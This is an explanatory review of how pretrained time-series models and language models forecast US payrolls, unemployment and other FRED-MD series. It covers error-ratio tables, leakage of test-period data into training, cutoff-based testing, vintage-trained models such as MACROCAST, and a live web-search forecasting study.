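FRED-MD is a St. Louis Fed database of more than 100 monthly US economic series. Carriero and colleagues used 120 of them, including the help-wanted index, and forecast every month from January 1985 to December 2019. They re-estimated the classical models as data accumulated and used the pretrained models as released. Of the six pretrained families from 2024, only Moirai, TimesFM and Chronos were competitive with an AR(1) model.

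The table gives RMSEs, relative to the AR(1) model's, for forecasts of single-month payroll growth and the level of the unemployment rate.

| Target | Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Moirai (large) | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll growth | 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Payroll growth | 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Payroll growth | 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
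| Payroll growth | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Unemployment rate | 3 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment rate | 6 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The pretrained models were the most accurate for next month's payroll growth, but a small neural network achieved part of their gain without pretraining. It used only the past twelve values of payroll growth and had an error ratio of 0.90 relative to the AR(1) model, so the AR(1) model is a weak benchmark for this series. For next month's unemployment rate, both classical models beat the AR(1) model and both pretrained models did worse than it, though not significantly. No model in the table had a lower error for unemployment than the factor model at any horizon.

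Over the 31 labour-market series, the small neural network had the lowest median ratio one month ahead, at 0.905, compared with 0.909 for Chronos, 0.910 for Moirai and 0.930 for the factor model. At three months TimesFM had the lowest, at 0.826, compared with 0.874 for the factor model. At twelve months every model was within about 1% of the AR(1) model. The help-wanted index is one of the 120 series, but the paper does not report errors for it separately.

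These results are for models from 2024. In August 2026, Carriero and colleagues added results for two newer versions, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0. Over all 120 series, Chronos-2 had a median ratio of 0.945 at one month and 0.979 at twelve months. The corresponding ratios were 0.961 and 0.993 for the first Chronos, and 0.965 and 0.999 for the factor model. Carriero and colleagues do not give separate labour-market results for the new versions.

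They also tried two ways of adapting the models. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on FRED-MD data, improved the forecasts only marginally. A hybrid, which adds a Bayesian VAR's forecast to a pretrained model's forecast of the VAR's errors, was more useful. At one month, the worst ratio for any series fell from 1.48 with TimesFM alone to 1.15 with the hybrid. The hybrid's median ratio was 0.980, barely below the 0.983 for the VAR alone.

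### When the training data include the test period

When a model trained in 2024 forecasts 2008, its training data may already include the 2008 values. Moirai's training data included a large part of FRED-MD, so Moirai may have learned from the values it had to predict. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

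To see how much hindsight can matter, Carriero and colleagues gave the classical models a similar advantage by estimating them on the whole sample up to December 2022. The Bayesian VAR and factor model then beat the AR(1) model for at least three quarters of the series and were clearly more accurate than the pretrained models. The correction is inexact because the VAR was estimated only on these series, which are a tiny part of the pretraining data. But it shows that hindsight can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does.

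For housing starts twelve months ahead, TimesFM's error was about half the AR(1) model's, and its forecasts followed the collapse that began in 2007 almost perfectly. Its training data cover those years, so this accuracy could come from forecasting skill, memorization or both.

### What language models remember about unemployment

A researcher has to describe a forecasting task to a language model in words. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify the indicator, its unit, whether to forecast a monthly or yearly change, and the format of the reply. The model can search the web several times before it answers with a number. It needs no table of past values, and the researchers do not fit it to the series.

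Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested the memory of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, by giving it the name of a variable and a date and asking for the value. It reproduced past unemployment rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. That accuracy would beat almost any real forecast in a historical test. In the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, for example, the AR model had a one-month RMSE of 0.16 points.

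Telling GPT-4o to ignore later information did not work in a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues. They instructed it to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards, but 40% of the time for quarters after its training data ended. The 40% figure probably rests on very few quarters (two right out of five would give it), but the near-perfect accuracy after 2010 is clear evidence that the model still used later information.

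Removing names, numbers and dates from the input is not reliable either. GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter and year from an earnings call with all of these masked. A researcher who asked such a model to judge labour shortages from old earnings calls could get an answer that reflects later events. Consolo and colleagues' phrase counts for the euro area do not have this problem, because counting words does not draw on knowledge of later events.

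Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove more generally that if a model's training data include the outcome, a correct forecast could reflect either skill or memory. Even a poor forecast may come from a model that has memorised the outcome but is following an instruction to answer as if it had not. A failed attempt to extract a value does not show that the model lacks it, because another prompt might succeed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a diagnostic for this bias, not a way to remove it. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out an econometric framework for using these models and argues that economists can manage leakage from the training data through their choice of model and research design.

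### How few months a cutoff leaves

The simplest such design is to test a model only on months after its training data end. A long-horizon forecast must also start no earlier than the cutoff, because otherwise the model may know the months in between. If $n$ months have passed since the cutoff, there are $n$ forecasts at one month ahead but only

$$n - h + 1$$

at $h$ months ahead, and they overlap. The table applies this to US job openings, with October 2026 as the last published month.

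| Model | Cutoff | Months since | Twelve-month forecasts | Separate twelve-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | End of training data, October 2023 | 36 | 25 | 3 |
| TimesFM-3 | Latest documented data, November 2023 | 35 | 24 | 2 |
| Chronos-2 | Release, October 2025 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| TimesFM-3 | Release, August 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A model's release date is the safer cutoff when the documentation of its training data may be incomplete, but using it leaves almost no data for testing TimesFM-3. Even 36 months is a short test period, since Gogas's strict rule missed most strong signals in simulated tests of 60 months.

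Ebrahim and colleagues relied on the documented dates. They took 101 FRED-MD series up to December 2024 and had each method forecast the next 18 months, to June 2026. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The medians were closer, at 0.411 and 0.426, because TimesFM-3 did badly on a few series, such as short-term interest rates, where it extended the cuts of 2024 much too far. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier, but it did not differ significantly from the other classical methods. Any leak of later data into its training should have helped TimesFM-3, so leakage cannot explain why its average error was higher than AutoARIMA's.

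All the forecasts in that test start from the same month, so the 101 series provide much less evidence than 101 separate tests would. Ebrahim and colleagues kept only series with no missing months, which presumably excluded the unemployment rate because it has no value for October 2025. They give no separate results for employment.

Simulated data avoid the cutoff problem, because no model can have seen series that did not exist when it was trained. On 7,200 simulated series, TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for any combination of series type and length. Every classical method had an average error at least 2.2 times that of the best method for at least one combination. This suggests that TimesFM-3 is a fairly safe choice for forecasting many varied series, but not that it is the most accurate for US employment.

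### Training only on what was known at the time

The long test period can be used again if the model's training data stop at each forecast date. *MACROCAST* meets this condition with a network of only about one million parameters. Its developers first trained the network on about ten million simulated series, which contain no real outcomes. For each monthly vintage of FRED-MD, they then estimated Bayesian VARs, factor models and AR models, simulated new series from them, and continued training on these simulations and on reshuffled blocks of the vintage. This further training takes about nine minutes per vintage.

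The test covers August 1999 to December 2024, with just over 300 monthly forecast dates, and compares forecasts with figures published about six months after the target month. It excludes January to June 2020 as target months. Horizon 0, which Carriero and colleagues call one month ahead, is the first month without data. The table again gives RMSEs relative to an AR(1) model's.

| Target | Horizon | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | MACROCAST |
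|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolls | 0 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.731 |
| Payrolls | 1 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.807 | 0.747 |
| Payrolls | 3 | 0.925 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| Payrolls | 12 | 1.042 | 1.022 | 0.963 | 1.009 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment | 0 | 0.834 | 1.011 | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment | 3 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.029 | 0.980 |
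| Unemployment | 12 | 1.046 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.036 | 1.001 |

The payroll results are the best evidence so far that pretraining can help with a labour-market series. The pretrained model cannot have memorised the outcomes, and its error was 25% lower than the AR(1) model's at horizon 1 and 10% lower at horizon 12. Its error was also 13% and 14% lower than the Bayesian VAR's at those horizons. However, the published significance tests compare each model only with the AR(1) model, which is a weak benchmark for payroll growth. That benchmark may have been even weaker after 2020, because the extreme pandemic months stayed in the data used to fit it.

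At the two shortest horizons, the Bayesian VAR forecast unemployment about as well as Chronos-2 and clearly better than MACROCAST. From horizon 3 onwards, no model beat the AR(1) model by more than about 3%. These forecasts are of the change in a single month, so the ratios are not comparable with the larger twelve-month gains that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found for the average change over a year.

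Across all labour-market series, MACROCAST had a median ratio of 0.958 at horizon 1 and 0.971 at horizon 12, compared with 0.935 and 0.991 for Chronos-2. The test omits the help-wanted index, so it has no result for vacancies either.

MACROCAST's design still reflects some hindsight, because its developers chose the network and the types of simulated series in the 2020s, when they already knew what kinds of shocks had occurred. Its advantage also varied over time. It forecast unemployment better than the AR(1) model around the 2008–09 crisis but worse as the labour market cooled in 2022–24.

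Researchers have applied the same idea to language models by training successive versions on text in date order. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider such models a valid way to test forecasts of the past. But a model trained only on text from before 2005 learns from much less data than a current one, so its results are weak evidence of how well the best current models forecast.

### Live forecasts

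In a live test, a model estimates a figure before its official release. Zhao and colleagues ran one for six months with four models that could search the web: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each model estimated 16 US indicators, including payroll employment and the unemployment rate, every hour from the last week of the month in question until the official release.

Their main score measures how well the estimates explain the reaction of share prices to each release. The predicted return is

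$$\hat r = \beta\,\frac{\text{model's estimate} - \text{economists' consensus}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the usual size of a surprise in that indicator and $\beta$ is the past effect of such a surprise on share prices. The consensus itself implies no surprise and a return of zero. With $SS$ as the sum of squared errors in predicting returns, the score is

$$\frac{SS_{\text{consensus}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{consensus}} + SS_{\text{model}}}$$

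Suppose share prices rise by 0.3% after a release and the model's estimate implied a rise of 0.1%. The squared errors are 0.09 for the consensus and 0.04 for the model, which gives a score of 0.38. A score of zero means the model did as well as the consensus.

GPT-5 did best of the four and tied with the consensus over all indicators, although results varied widely by indicator. The score gives more weight to releases that matter to investors, but it measures accuracy only indirectly, because share prices also react to other details in the same release. A second score simulates hourly one-dollar bets on the range that contains the model's estimate. On this score, several of the models were competitive with the Chicago Fed's unemployment forecast.

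Zhao and colleagues ran three tests of whether the models had found the consensus online and repeated it, and found no evidence that they had. The larger weakness is that six months contain only about six unemployment releases, and hundreds of hourly bets on one release all depend on the same figure. The language models tested also date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

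Live testing of a single model version is slow because a monthly series adds only twelve outcomes a year. Amazon released Chronos-2 about 19 months after the first Chronos. By then, a monthly series had added fewer than 20 outcomes for testing the original.
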